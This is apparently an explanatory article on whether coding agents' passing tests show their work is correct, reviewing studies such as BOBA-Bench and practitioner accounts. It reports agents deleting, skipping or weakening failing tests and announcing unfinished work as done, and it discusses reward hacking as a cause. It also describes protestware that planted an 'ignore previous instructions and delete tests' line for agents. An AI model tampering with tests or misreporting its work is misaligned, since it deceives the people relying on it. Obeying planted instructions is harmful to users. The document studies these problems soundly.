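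These models are old, and they weren't very good at the task even with correct code. In a later revision, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers. It accepted 92% of the correct assertions when they appeared with correct code and 65% when they appeared with faulty code. It did better than all four older models with correct code, but its drop was the largest, and Codestral, one of the older models, accepted more with faulty code (72%). The researchers also warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs, but its judgments still mostly followed the code.

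Names also mattered. A reader can see what a test's author intended from a name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath". When the researchers replaced such names with "test0" and "var0", accuracy fell by up to 15 points. This fits Willison's view that agents learn from a project's existing tests.

In this study, models saw faulty code only when judging assertions, not when writing their own. The 2026 experiment had models write assertions for faulty code.

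### What the tests do later

A test an agent writes usually stays in the suite long after the session ends, and during a long unattended run the agent may build on it for hours. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests through the later history of three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

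The researchers started from 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge. They inserted small faults, such as a reversed comparison or a different constant, into the functions that each pull request changed. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that caught it. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and had it write a test for the changed lines. Haiku had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed.

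Running each test on both the faulty and the correct code gives four possible outcomes:

| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

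The mistaken refund test belongs in the second row. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the call should raise an error, which a person who knew the function's purpose would surely have found odd.

Tests that enforced the fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio is largely a result of their procedure. The model had to keep revising its test until it passed on the faulty code or six turns ran out. A test that passes on that code can't reveal the fault, so the few revealing tests are ones that were still failing after the last turn. Existing test generators would have discarded them, even though a failing test was the only sign that something was wrong. The researchers recommend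 reporting such failures to a person as possible bugs.

To see whether the bad tests would last, they inserted the same fault into each later version of the project, up to 49 pull requests on, and ran the test again. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty lines. The generated tests ended up detecting the fault in only seven of the 2,480 pairs of faults and tests, each time because later changes made the faulty code crash. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

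The study shows that ordinary development around a bad test rarely disturbs it. It doesn't show that real bugs would survive this well, because the real projects never contained these faults, so no user complained about one and no maintainer looked for one. The inserted faults are also simpler than many real ones, and some were plainly unrealistic. The researchers used only one small model, which seems to have worked mainly from code, without a written account of what the change was supposed to do. An agent with the user's request in its session has more information, although the July experiment suggests it may not make much use of it.

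When someone fixes the fault, a test that has passed for months fails because it checks for the faulty behavior. The programmer then has to work out whether the fix broke something or the test was always wrong, perhaps by reading through old changes to both. If an agent makes the fix and also has to keep the tests passing, it could mistake the failure for a regression and put the fault back.

A programmer who corrects the refund function to count from delivery would have to change `False` to `True` in the old test or delete the test, and either would be right. A reviewer who doesn't know the refund rule would see only that somebody changed the code, a test failed, and the same person then changed the test.

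## The case that agents remove inconvenient tests when refactoring

When someone changes code, sees a test fail and then changes the test, a reviewer has reason to check the change closely. But careful programmers do this routinely when refactoring, so an agent that removes a test its code should have passed makes much the same edits as one that is refactoring properly.

### Why good tests fail during refactoring

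Refactoring adds no feature for a programmer to try out, so the main evidence that the program still behaves as it did is the test suite. The tests passed before the change and should still pass after it.

Tests refer to parts of the program by name, so if an agent renames a function, every test that uses the old name fails, even though the function still returns the right answers. Moving a function to another file breaks the tests that import it from the old file, and merging two functions breaks the tests of whichever one disappears. Some tests also check how a program computes a result, for instance that one function calls another, and restructuring the code can break these tests without changing any results.

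A large refactoring can cause dozens of these failures at once. Most of the tests need only a new name, and a few have nothing left to check. If the agent has also broken something, the test that shows it is one failure in a long list, and the agent is already editing the test files, so deleting that test looks like routine cleanup.

### Obsolete tests and inconvenient ones

A reviewer who finds a deleted test can ask whether the program should still do what the test checked. For example, if a shop has stopped giving refunds, its refund tests are obsolete and should be deleted, but if it still gives them, the tests were only inconvenient.

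The question is easier to answer for refactoring than for other work, because refactoring should preserve all of the program's behaviour. In pytest's terms, a refactoring may change how a test arranges its data and acts on the program, because names and locations have changed, but it should rarely change what the test asserts. If a test expected a return value of `True` before the refactoring, it should still expect `True` afterwards.

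Some deletions are fine by this standard. When an agent merges two identical functions that each had their own tests, half of those tests become duplicates. A test may also cover an internal helper that the new structure doesn't need. In either case, the agent should be able to say which remaining test covers the behaviour, or why no user of the program could notice the difference.

A reviewer who doesn't know the shop's rules can restore the old test, correct only the names in it, and run it on the new code. If it fails, the program has probably stopped doing something it used to do. The new code may still be correct, because the old test may have enforced a fault, as in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues. But refactoring shouldn't change behaviour, so someone who knows the rule should decide whether to accept the change.

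### 199 out of 199

Suppose the shop's refund function is correct and its suite has 200 tests, all passing. One is the colleague's test from earlier, which expects `True` for the return on 5 April. The software also has two small date functions:

```python
def days_since_purchase(order, day):
    return (day - order.purchased_on).days

def days_since_delivery(order, day):
    return (day - order.delivered_on).days
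```

The shop uses the purchase function for a price guarantee and the delivery function for refunds. The two functions look almost the same. When a user asks an agent to clean up duplicated code, the agent replaces both with one function, `order_age`, which counts from purchase.

For the return on 5 April, `order_age` gives 35 days where the old delivery function gave 28. The shop's software now refuses the refund, so the colleague's test fails. The tests all call the refund and price-guarantee functions, not the date functions, so no test fails just because a function name has disappeared. The other 199 tests pass, including the earlier one for a return on 20 March.

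A small fix would be to have `order_age` take the starting date as an argument and have the refund code pass in the delivery date. But suppose the agent instead decides that the failing test belongs to the old date functions, deletes it, and reports that every test passes.

| Stage | Tests passing | Pass rate | A customer who returns an order 28 days after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refactoring | 200 of 200 | 100% | gets a refund |
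| After the merge | 199 of 200 | 99.5% | gets refused |
| After the deletion | 199 of 199 | 100% | gets refused |

If *p* of *n* tests pass, deleting a failing one raises the pass rate from *p*/*n* to *p*/(*n* − 1), whatever the test was for. The deletion doesn't improve the program, which is still worse than it was before the refactoring. A reviewer who compares the totals would see the number of tests fall, for example from 200 to 199, but a good refactoring can also reduce that number.

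### Quieter ways to silence a test

Deletion is the easiest kind of tampering to spot. An agent can also weaken a test and leave it in the file. With the refund test, the options would look like this:

| What the agent does | In the refund test | What pytest then reports |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test, or turns it into a comment | The check no longer exists | 199 passed |
| Skips it | A marker tells pytest not to run the test | 199 passed, 1 skipped |
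| Loosens the check | The test accepts either `True` or `False` | 200 passed |
| Changes the expected answer | `True` becomes `False` | 200 passed |
| Uses a stand-in for the tested part | A fake refund function always returns `True` | 200 passed |

Stand-ins, which programmers often call mocks, have a proper use. A refund test might use a fake payment service so that running the test doesn't move real money. But a mock defeats the purpose of a test when it replaces what the test is meant to check.

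In *Agent Harness Engineering*, software engineer Addy Osmani suggests turning each mistake an agent makes into a permanent rule. If he accidentally accepted a change containing a commented-out test, he would tell future agents to delete or fix tests but never comment them out. He would also have a script search each change for `.skip(` and `xit(`, which mark skipped tests in JavaScript. This search finds skipped tests easily, but it wouldn't detect `True` being changed to `False`. An agent could also obey the rule against commenting out tests by deleting the refund test.

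### What programmers report

Kent Beck, the programmer who popularised test-driven development, calls coding agents "genies". In *Genie Wants to Leap*, he writes that he has seen agents get stuck in endless loops, delete assertions and whole tests, and fake large parts of a program when a task becomes too complicated to finish in small steps.

Beck's main example is a refactoring. He had a data structure whose keys were all `uint64` integers and asked an agent to make a general version that could take keys of any type. The agent replaced `uint64` a little at a time until the resulting problems made further progress impossible. Beck doesn't say that the agent deleted tests on this occasion, but the summary on his website describes deleting tests as something agents resort to when a large refactoring gets stuck.

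He recommends keeping the old and new versions side by side for a while:

1. Give the data structure a type parameter, but don't use it yet.
2. Test a version in which that parameter is set to `uint64`.
3. Add a second field for the new kind of key, and write every key to both fields.
4. Change the code, place by place, to read from the new field.
5. Stop writing to the old field, delete it, and give its name to the new one.

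The code compiles and the tests run after every step, so a new failure almost certainly comes from the last small change. Similarly, with the refund rule, the agent could have kept `days_since_delivery` while it introduced `order_age`, run both on the same order, and seen that the results were 28 and 35.

The Pixel Pioneers' *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025) also reports that Beck has trouble stopping agents from deleting unit tests. He considers test-driven development a "superpower" when working with agents because those tests catch the regressions agents introduce.

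Another programmer, Mark Striebeck, gives the fullest account of a refactoring in *When Coding Agents Declare Victory Too Early*. He was reorganising a server's separate functions into classes to make the server easier to test. As he had expected, many tests broke because they still called the old functions. The agent carried on refactoring other things and began adding a compatibility layer so that the old function calls would keep working. Striebeck told it not to, because he thought the layer would add complexity and defeat the purpose of the refactoring.

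The agent then began updating the tests, but it repeatedly fixed only some of them and announced that the main work was finished. It once said that the remaining test files could be updated "incrementally as needed". When Striebeck pasted in the failures, the agent fixed a few more and again said it was finished. Watching it closely, he found that it was marking failing tests as skipped.

He eventually built a set of reusable test components himself and told the agent to apply them. He also told it not to delete tests, skip them or remove assertions, and to ask him about any test that seemed obsolete or broken. He mentions no more skipped tests after that, but the agent still stopped early and left many tests failing.

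The compatibility layer that annoyed Striebeck resembles the temporary overlap that Beck recommends. While the old calls still worked, the agent could have moved the tests over a few at a time and kept the suite running. But Beck removes the old version at the end, and Striebeck had no particular reason to trust this agent to do that.

Striebeck saw this happen and quotes the agent's messages, but he doesn't name the agent or say how many tests it skipped. Beck gives no numbers, and Andrew Ng's *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together* has only one line about an agent that made tests easier to pass. People are also more likely to write about an agent that wrecked a test suite than about one that renamed a function without incident. These accounts are good evidence that agents do this, even during ordinary refactorings, but they can't show how often. Ng's and The Pixel Pioneers'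 accounts are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models of that time.

Anthropic evidently regards the removal of tests as a realistic problem. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects that take many sessions, each of which the agent starts with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent's instructions, as quoted in ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, include the sentence "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

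The tests in that setup are entries in a list of features, each with steps for checking it and a pass or fail mark. For a copy of Anthropic's claude.ai website, an initial agent wrote more than 200 entries, all marked as failing. According to ZenML, the list uses JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to change or delete entries improperly than in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. This suggests that Anthropic's engineers had seen the model do so. A ban on all edits makes sense for this kind of list because the features stay the same however the agent organises the code. It would be awkward in a refactoring like Striebeck's, where most of the work was editing tests.

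Agents have also encountered an explicit instruction to delete tests. On 25 May 2026 Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing library jqwik and opposes generative AI, released a version that printed a line telling agents to ignore their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Control codes erased the line from a terminal before a person could read it, but it stayed in the raw output. Nesbitt (2026), in *protestware for coding agents*, points out that an agent reads this output when someone asks it to fix a failing build. Accounts differ on whether any agent obeyed. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) answers "mostly no" and reports that Claude Code flagged the instruction and refused to follow it. That evidence may come from a single user, since Jacobs, in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, attributes a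 similar observation to Ramon Batllet, the developer who raised the issue. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article drawing on The Register, reports that several agents deleted files. Link later replaced the instruction with one telling agents not to use the library. Even if some agents obeyed, they were following an outside instruction, so the episode is little evidence of why agents remove tests when nobody has told them to.

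### Why an agent would do it

Ng describes his teams' case as reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task it is meant to measure. Developers train coding models partly by having them attempt programming tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. If a model can edit the tests undetected during training, tampering with them earns the same reward as writing a correct program.

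A simple calculation shows when tampering would pay. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability *q* and earns a reward of 1 if it does. Tampering always makes the tests pass, but the training process catches it with probability *c* and then gives no reward. An honest attempt earns *q* on average and tampering earns 1 − *c*, so tampering pays better whenever

*q* < 1 − *c*

Even if training catches 80% of tampering, a model still gets more reward on average by tampering on any task that it solves honestly less than 20% of the time. This would fit Beck's observation that agents delete tests when the work has become too complicated for them. But training can reinforce tampering only if the model sometimes tries it, and neither Beck nor Ng could see how the models they used were trained.

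Beck also attributes the behaviour to reward, writing that an agent will "reward itself" if it can plausibly claim to have added a feature. Taken literally, this is misleading, because an agent doesn't normally receive a training reward while it works for a user. It could still have learned the habit during training.

Another possibility is that agents take their instructions too literally. Someone who types "make the tests pass" wants working code, but an agent can also satisfy the literal instruction by deleting the failing tests. If this were the whole explanation, telling the agent not to delete tests should be enough to prevent it. Striebeck's experience gives this some support, since he reports no further skipping after he set his rules.

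In *Persistent Prompting*, Beck (2025) complains that he has to tell agents the same things over and over. One of his rules is to commit code (save it to the project's history) only when all the tests pass, and another begins "Never delete tests". The first rule gives agents a reason to delete failing tests, which the second then has to prevent. He may have to repeat himself because agents disregard the rules, or only because each new session starts without them.

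The agent may also believe that the test is wrong. Testing instructor Gil Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, discusses an agent that rewrites a failing test and says the test was at fault. An agent could easily reach that conclusion in the refund example. It has decided to count an order's age from purchase, so a test that allows a refund on day 35 looks like a leftover from an older policy. The agent would then honestly tell the user that it was removing an outdated test.

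Models do make this kind of mistake when they judge tests. In the experiment by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, GPT-5-mini rejected correct assertions far more often when it saw them with faulty code. It was only judging the assertions and had no tests to pass, so it had nothing to gain by rejecting one. An agent that has introduced a fault while refactoring is in a similar position, except that it can also delete the test.

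Zilberfeld argues that only the test run is proof, and that the rest is the agent's opinion. He is right that an agent's confidence is a poor reason to discard a test. But a failing run shows only that the code and the test are inconsistent, and somebody still has to find out which is wrong. Tests are sometimes wrong, so an agent that could never say so would be less useful.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they call for different remedies. An agent that deletes the refund test because it thinks the test is outdated should keep it once it is told that the thirty days run from delivery. If training has taught the agent to remove failing tests, it might delete the test even when it knows the rule. Striebeck's instruction to ask about any test that seems obsolete would help with an honest mistake, because the agent would have to ask the user whether the shop still accepts a return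 28 days after delivery.

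## Whether an agent's own passing tests show that its work is right

An agent can leave every existing test alone and still report wrong work as finished, because its own tests may pass on a wrong program. The earlier calculation of what a pass is worth can also be written with odds:

odds(right | pass) = odds(right) × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

If the last ratio is 1, the pass tells the user nothing. In the invented example with 15 shared errors, it was about 1.2.

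### How often a pass comes before a mistake

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), by two researchers at Amazon, provides the most direct measurement of whether an agent's own passing tests show that its work is right. Cuadron and Gupta built a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for changes that developers had made to a program and its tests together, and turned each change into a request. A language model wrote the specification from the developers' tests, which the agent never sees.

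There are 280 chains, each made up of twenty consecutive requests. For each request, the agent edits the code, runs whatever it likes and submits when it thinks it has finished. The next request arrives in a new conversation, with the code as the agent left it. Nobody tells the agent whether its earlier work was right or that the requests form a chain. Ten models went through every chain eight times. Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss when an agent submits a request as done but the hidden tests for that request fail.

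They then looked at 55,487 submissions and found that the agent had run some tests before 97% of them. Submissions that came after a clean run, meaning one with no failing tests, failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. So a clean run raised the odds that the work was right by about 4%, from about 10.6 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Of the failed submissions, 59% came after a clean run.

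Testing may have improved the programs a good deal and still left a final pass almost useless as evidence that the work is right. An agent that sees a test fail usually fixes the code and runs the test again. The hidden tests grade only what it submits, so mistakes it has already fixed aren't counted, and the failures that remain are largely ones its own tests couldn't find. The submissions without a clean run also can't serve as an untested comparison group, because nearly all the agents had run some kind of test.

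The hidden tests can also be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had one model sort 4,787 failures by cause and another rerun the doubtful ones. The second model attributed 795 failures, about one in six, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. An agent can hardly write a test for an unstated requirement. No person checked these labels, and in an earlier round two model judges assigned the same label only 55% of the time, so the true share could be quite different.

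Regressions, rather than misreadings, were the most common kind of first failure in a chain (44%). The broken behaviour usually came from an earlier request in the same chain, which the agent had handled in a conversation it could no longer see. Passing tests can mislead because the expected answer in a test is wrong, as in the refund example, or because no test covers the behaviour that broke.

### What agents put in their tests

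A test file can run code without checking the result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind CodeT) examined the test files that five models wrote while fixing real bugs. The files contained 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that print a value, or about five print statements for every assertion.

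Printing a result can help, because an agent that runs `print(refund_allowed(order, date(2026, 4, 5)))` sees `False` and can consider whether that is right. But an agent that counts the thirty days from purchase will accept `False` as correct. And a file that only prints results will fail only if the program crashes, whatever the results are.

Assertions can also miss a mistake if the input is badly chosen. For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), software engineer Dan Luu had agents write a decoder for Zstd, a compression format. At the highest effort setting, the agents generally got their own tests to pass, but the tests were poor. Part of the format requires reversing a stream of bits, which agents often failed to do. Their tests missed this because they used palindromes, which are the same in both directions. Some agents tested a feature that handles four streams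 at once with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass. Others wrote the wrong expected answer into the test.

The return on 20 March in the refund example has the same weakness as a palindrome, since both readings of the rule allow it.

### Asking for more tests, or better ones

If agents' tests are often weak, it matters whether agents do better work when they write more of them. Chen and colleagues compared six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. OpenAI has since found faulty tests in the set. The agents ran in a simple harness whose prompt suggested testing edge cases but left the rest to the model.

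| Model | Tasks on which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and did nearly as well as the leader. However, the two models differ in other ways, and a stronger model may need fewer tests. GPT-5.2 could also run the project's existing tests or try things out on the command line, neither of which counts as writing a test file. Agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times on average, against 4.82 on tasks they solved), but this is weak evidence about whether the tests helped, since people also test more when they are stuck.

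The better comparison is between runs of the same model with different prompts. The researchers asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
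| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case, because it went from writing almost no test files to writing them on nearly every task. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Writing tests also increased its output tokens by about 20%. Without new test files, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek used 33% fewer.

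Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that agents work equally well without tests. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, some runs used different versions of the harness, and the interval for Kimi includes a loss of more than six points. DeepSeek's tests may have helped it. On the 373 tasks where it actually stopped writing tests, it failed 49 that it had previously solved and solved 28 that it had previously failed. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek had originally done better on tasks where it wrote tests, so some decline there was likely anyway.

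The experiment also provides little evidence about tests that check results well, because the files that Kimi and DeepSeek stopped writing were mostly print statements. Removing a file that prints five values and checks one of them is a much smaller loss than removing a test that contains the right answer.

Luu tried to get better tests by asking agents for them. He compared 26 prompts. One added nothing, and each of the others added a different instruction, such as "Use test-driven development" or the name of a testing tool. He also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Luu gave the agents the published Zstd standard with its corrections, but no access to the internet or to the hidden tests that would grade them. He used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at the highest setting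 he reports. He scored each condition by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

He wrote down his predictions beforehand:

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development will do worse than most | 55% | Correct |
| Formal methods (mathematical proofs about the program) won't do better | 52% | Correct, though because agents used them so badly |
| "Make no mistakes" won't beat no instruction | 95% | Correct: slightly ahead, but within the noise |
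| A popular Rust testing skill won't do better | 65% | Correct |
| The official skill for a tool called Hegel won't do better | 65% | Correct |
| A testing skill from the security firm Trail of Bits won't do better | 55% | Correct |

No prompt did dramatically better than the rest, and the one with no testing instruction finished well above average. When Luu named a technique, agents mostly wrote their usual tests in a new format or applied the technique to something unimportant. With proof tools, they proved facts about array bounds, which hadn't been causing bugs. When told to use Rust's ordinary test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort but weren't right more often.

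Test-driven development changed how the agents worked. In 67 of 160 runs, they had a failing test before they had written much of the program, which never happened without an instruction. They also wrote twice as many tests. But more of those tests used easy inputs, such as the four identical streams, and the results were worse. This fits Böckeler's smaller experiment, in which telling agents to write tests first didn't help either.

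Differential testing, which compares the outputs of separate implementations, came third from last. It depends on the implementations being independent, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. None of the 160 agents wrote two full decoders. In the cases where the comparison might have caught a bug, the agents wrote the same thing twice, including the bug.

A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest, although he had expected it to be mediocre. It tells the agent to list likely mistakes and "plausible alternative interpretations" before coding, then find a check on which they give different results. For the refund rule, the agent would test a return made between the two deadlines, which would at least give it a reason to ask the user which answer is right. Agents followed the skill only in part. In one run, the agent identified the reversed bits as a risk, worked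 out the result separately and audited its code, but then tested with a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions.

Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, and his post leaves out most of the experimental details. Zstd is an unusual program, full of operations on single bits, though he saw much the same with the email protocol IMAP in 40 runs per condition. The examples of missed bugs are more convincing than the exact order, because it is easy to see why a palindrome fails to catch reversed bits. Luu also reports that a few more sentences of guidance, written after looking at what the agent has done, often correct the agent quickly, so the finding is about agents given a short instruction and no supervision. These agents also had less to misread than one working from "refunds within 30 days of delivery", because the standard states in detail what a decoder must do.

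### Tests that reject correct programs

If a model writes tests from the specification alone, the code can't influence them. Cuadron and Gupta had four models do this, then ran each suite on the developers' correct program and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed the wrong programs | Projects with a wrong program to test |
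|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Test suites that reject wrong programs are less useful if they often reject correct ones too. GPT-5.6's suites rejected about half of the wrong programs and 70% of the correct ones. Only GLM-5.2's suites rejected wrong programs clearly more often than correct ones. The samples are tiny. With seven projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5's 13% runs from 1% to 29%, and the correct programs come from a different and larger set of projects than the wrong ones. The reliable result is in the first column, where at best 56% of the suites accepted a correct program.

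A test suite that rejects correct code also does harm, because an agent normally responds to a failing test by changing something. If the code was right, the agent either breaks the code to satisfy the test or rewrites the test to match the code, and the suite passes either way.

Cuadron and Gupta used a larger sample in an experiment on code review. They took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed every implementation without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers could write and run tests, and almost always did, but their tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of the pairs, depending on the reviewer. The reviewers could see the code they were testing, which had also weakened the tests in the experiment by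 Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis.

Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 42% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but accepted 77% of the wrong implementations.

Each GPT model also accepted far more of its own wrong implementations (68% to 82%) than of other models' (37% to 52%), even though the authorship was hidden. This would be expected if a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it checks its own code.

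### What a silent miss does to the next request

On average, 51% of the chains ended with a program that passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, at 39.2%. The average falls to 39% if a chain counts only when every request passed at its own step and nothing ever broke.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the 95% of requests that agents complete when they get them one at a time. That sounds like a collapse, but much of it is multiplication. If an agent fails each request with probability *h*, the chance of getting through twenty without a failure is

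(1 − *h*)²⁰

With *h* = 5% this is 36%. The rates measured up to the first failure in a chain were about 3% to 6% per request. With those rates, the formula predicts the stricter results to within three percentage points for every model. The looser figure of 51% is higher because some chains failed along the way and recovered. So the headline numbers would look much the same even if mistakes had no effect on later work.

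To find out whether they have an effect, the researchers looked at the request right after a silent miss. They counted only failures of that request's own tests, so that the old mistake wouldn't count twice. Across five models, the failure rate was on average 18 percentage points higher than after a request that had passed.

However, that gap could arise because hard requests come in runs, since a difficult part of a project stays difficult for a while. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same follow-up requests on the developers' correct code.

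| Model | Next request fails after a verified one | Next request fails after a silent miss | Those same requests fail on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of building on broken code, which is 8.7 points for Fable 5, 15.0 for Astra and 19.4 for Kimi. Harder requests therefore account for about half of Fable 5's original gap and over a third of Astra's, while Kimi's came entirely from the broken code. The interval for Fable 5 runs from −2.2 to 20.4 points, so the broken code may have had no effect on that model. The comparison is imperfect because the attempts on the developers' code started a fresh conversation and two of the models ran with different settings.

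With the refund rule, for example, suppose the next request is to email customers a week before their refund period ends. An agent that finds a refund function with passing tests that counts from the purchase date would probably time the emails from that date too, leaving the shop with two features that are consistent with each other but both wrong.

Agents seldom fix these failures later. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the hidden tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, mostly within the next request or two. Agent-written code isn't in itself hard to build on. When every earlier request had passed its hidden tests, agents did nearly as well building on their own code as on the developers', with a gap of less than four points for every model.

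### What two words from outside recover

Users can often tell that a program is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta imitated such a user by telling the agent, after a silent miss, only that verification had failed. They then gave it one chance to fix the work before the next request.

Five models repaired 29% to 45% of their misses when they still had the earlier conversation. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did after work that was right the first time. After a failed repair, the next request failed about as often as it did after any other silent miss. Restarting the agent on the same broken code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from the information in the message rather than from a second look.

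When each request started a fresh conversation, the agents repaired only a tenth to a third of their misses. Giving them the message after every failed request still raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Across the ten models, the gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and was statistically significant for seven.

It also required between 47 and 294 extra model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent told only that something is wrong may change code that was fine.

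The benefit of repeating the message shrank quickly. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired 30% of their misses after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three messages saying only that the work was wrong. In the refund case, telling the agent "a return on 5 April should be accepted" would be far more useful than telling it "wrong, try again".

Occasional false alarms did little damage. With two models, the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random. After about 98% of the needless repair rounds, the work still passed, and rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points. A user who sometimes complains about correct work is therefore still useful to the agent. When the researchers rejected half of the correct submissions, most of the benefit disappeared.

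For a good part of their misses, the agents could do the work correctly once they knew it was wrong, but their own passing tests hadn't revealed the errors.

### What would change the answer

BOBA-Bench is the best evidence here on whether passing tests show that an agent's work is right, but it is a preprint with some large gaps. It covers only Python, and many of the projects are small, with a median of about 420 lines of code at the start of their first chain. Models wrote and checked the specifications, and the planned human review hasn't happened yet. In a trial before the benchmark's release, two models failed to solve one in five specifications in up to 16 attempts. Cuadron and Gupta judged these hard but fair and kept them, and agents in the chains did only slightly worse on them than on the rest. Cuadron and Gupta have published the requests, the hidden tests and the agents' records,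 so other researchers can check their work.

The benchmark also differs from ordinary use in a way that probably makes the agents look better. Its specifications have a median length of 493 words and describe behaviour that the hidden tests check, so an agent has much less to guess than it would from the shop's six-word rule. On the other hand, a user in ordinary work can answer questions and would notice some of the mistakes.

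The simplest reason to trust an agent's own tests more would be a repeat of the submission count with a different result. In BOBA-Bench, 91.4% of submissions were correct to begin with. For a program that passes to have a 99% chance of being correct, tests that accept every correct program would have to reject about 89% of the wrong ones the agent would otherwise submit. The reviewers' tests distinguished wrong programs from their correct partners at most 13% of the time.

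It would also help to know how much testing improves the program before the agent submits it, which that count doesn't measure. Someone would have to give the same model the same requests with and without the ability to run any tests, several times each. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they only discouraged new test files and left the existing tests available. If agents solved far more requests when they could run tests, programmers would have a strong reason to keep them testing, even if passing the final tests was still almost no evidence that the work was right.

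## Whether a separate tester or another source of answers removes the shared error

An agent's own tests often miss its mistakes, so programmers have tried getting tests from elsewhere. Programmers can change when the tests are written, which session or model writes them, or where the expected answers come from.

| What changes | Shared errors this can remove | Shared errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
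| The time: tests come before the code | Slips copied from the code into the tests | Misreadings of the request |
| The session: the tester sees only the specification | Copied slips, and misreadings that arose by chance in the first session | Misreadings the model makes nearly every time |
| The model | Misreadings peculiar to one model | Misreadings common to both models |
| The source of the expected answer | Any misreading in a case the source covers | Mistakes in the source, and cases it leaves out |

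For the refund rule, only the last row adds information about what the shop wants. In the other three rows, a model still has to infer this from the same six words.

### Tests from a fresh session

Writing tests first only helps if the code doesn't influence them later. In the experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, tests detected fewer faults when the faulty code was in the model's conversation (14%) than when it wasn't (about 25%). An agent that does everything in one session can also rewrite its early tests.

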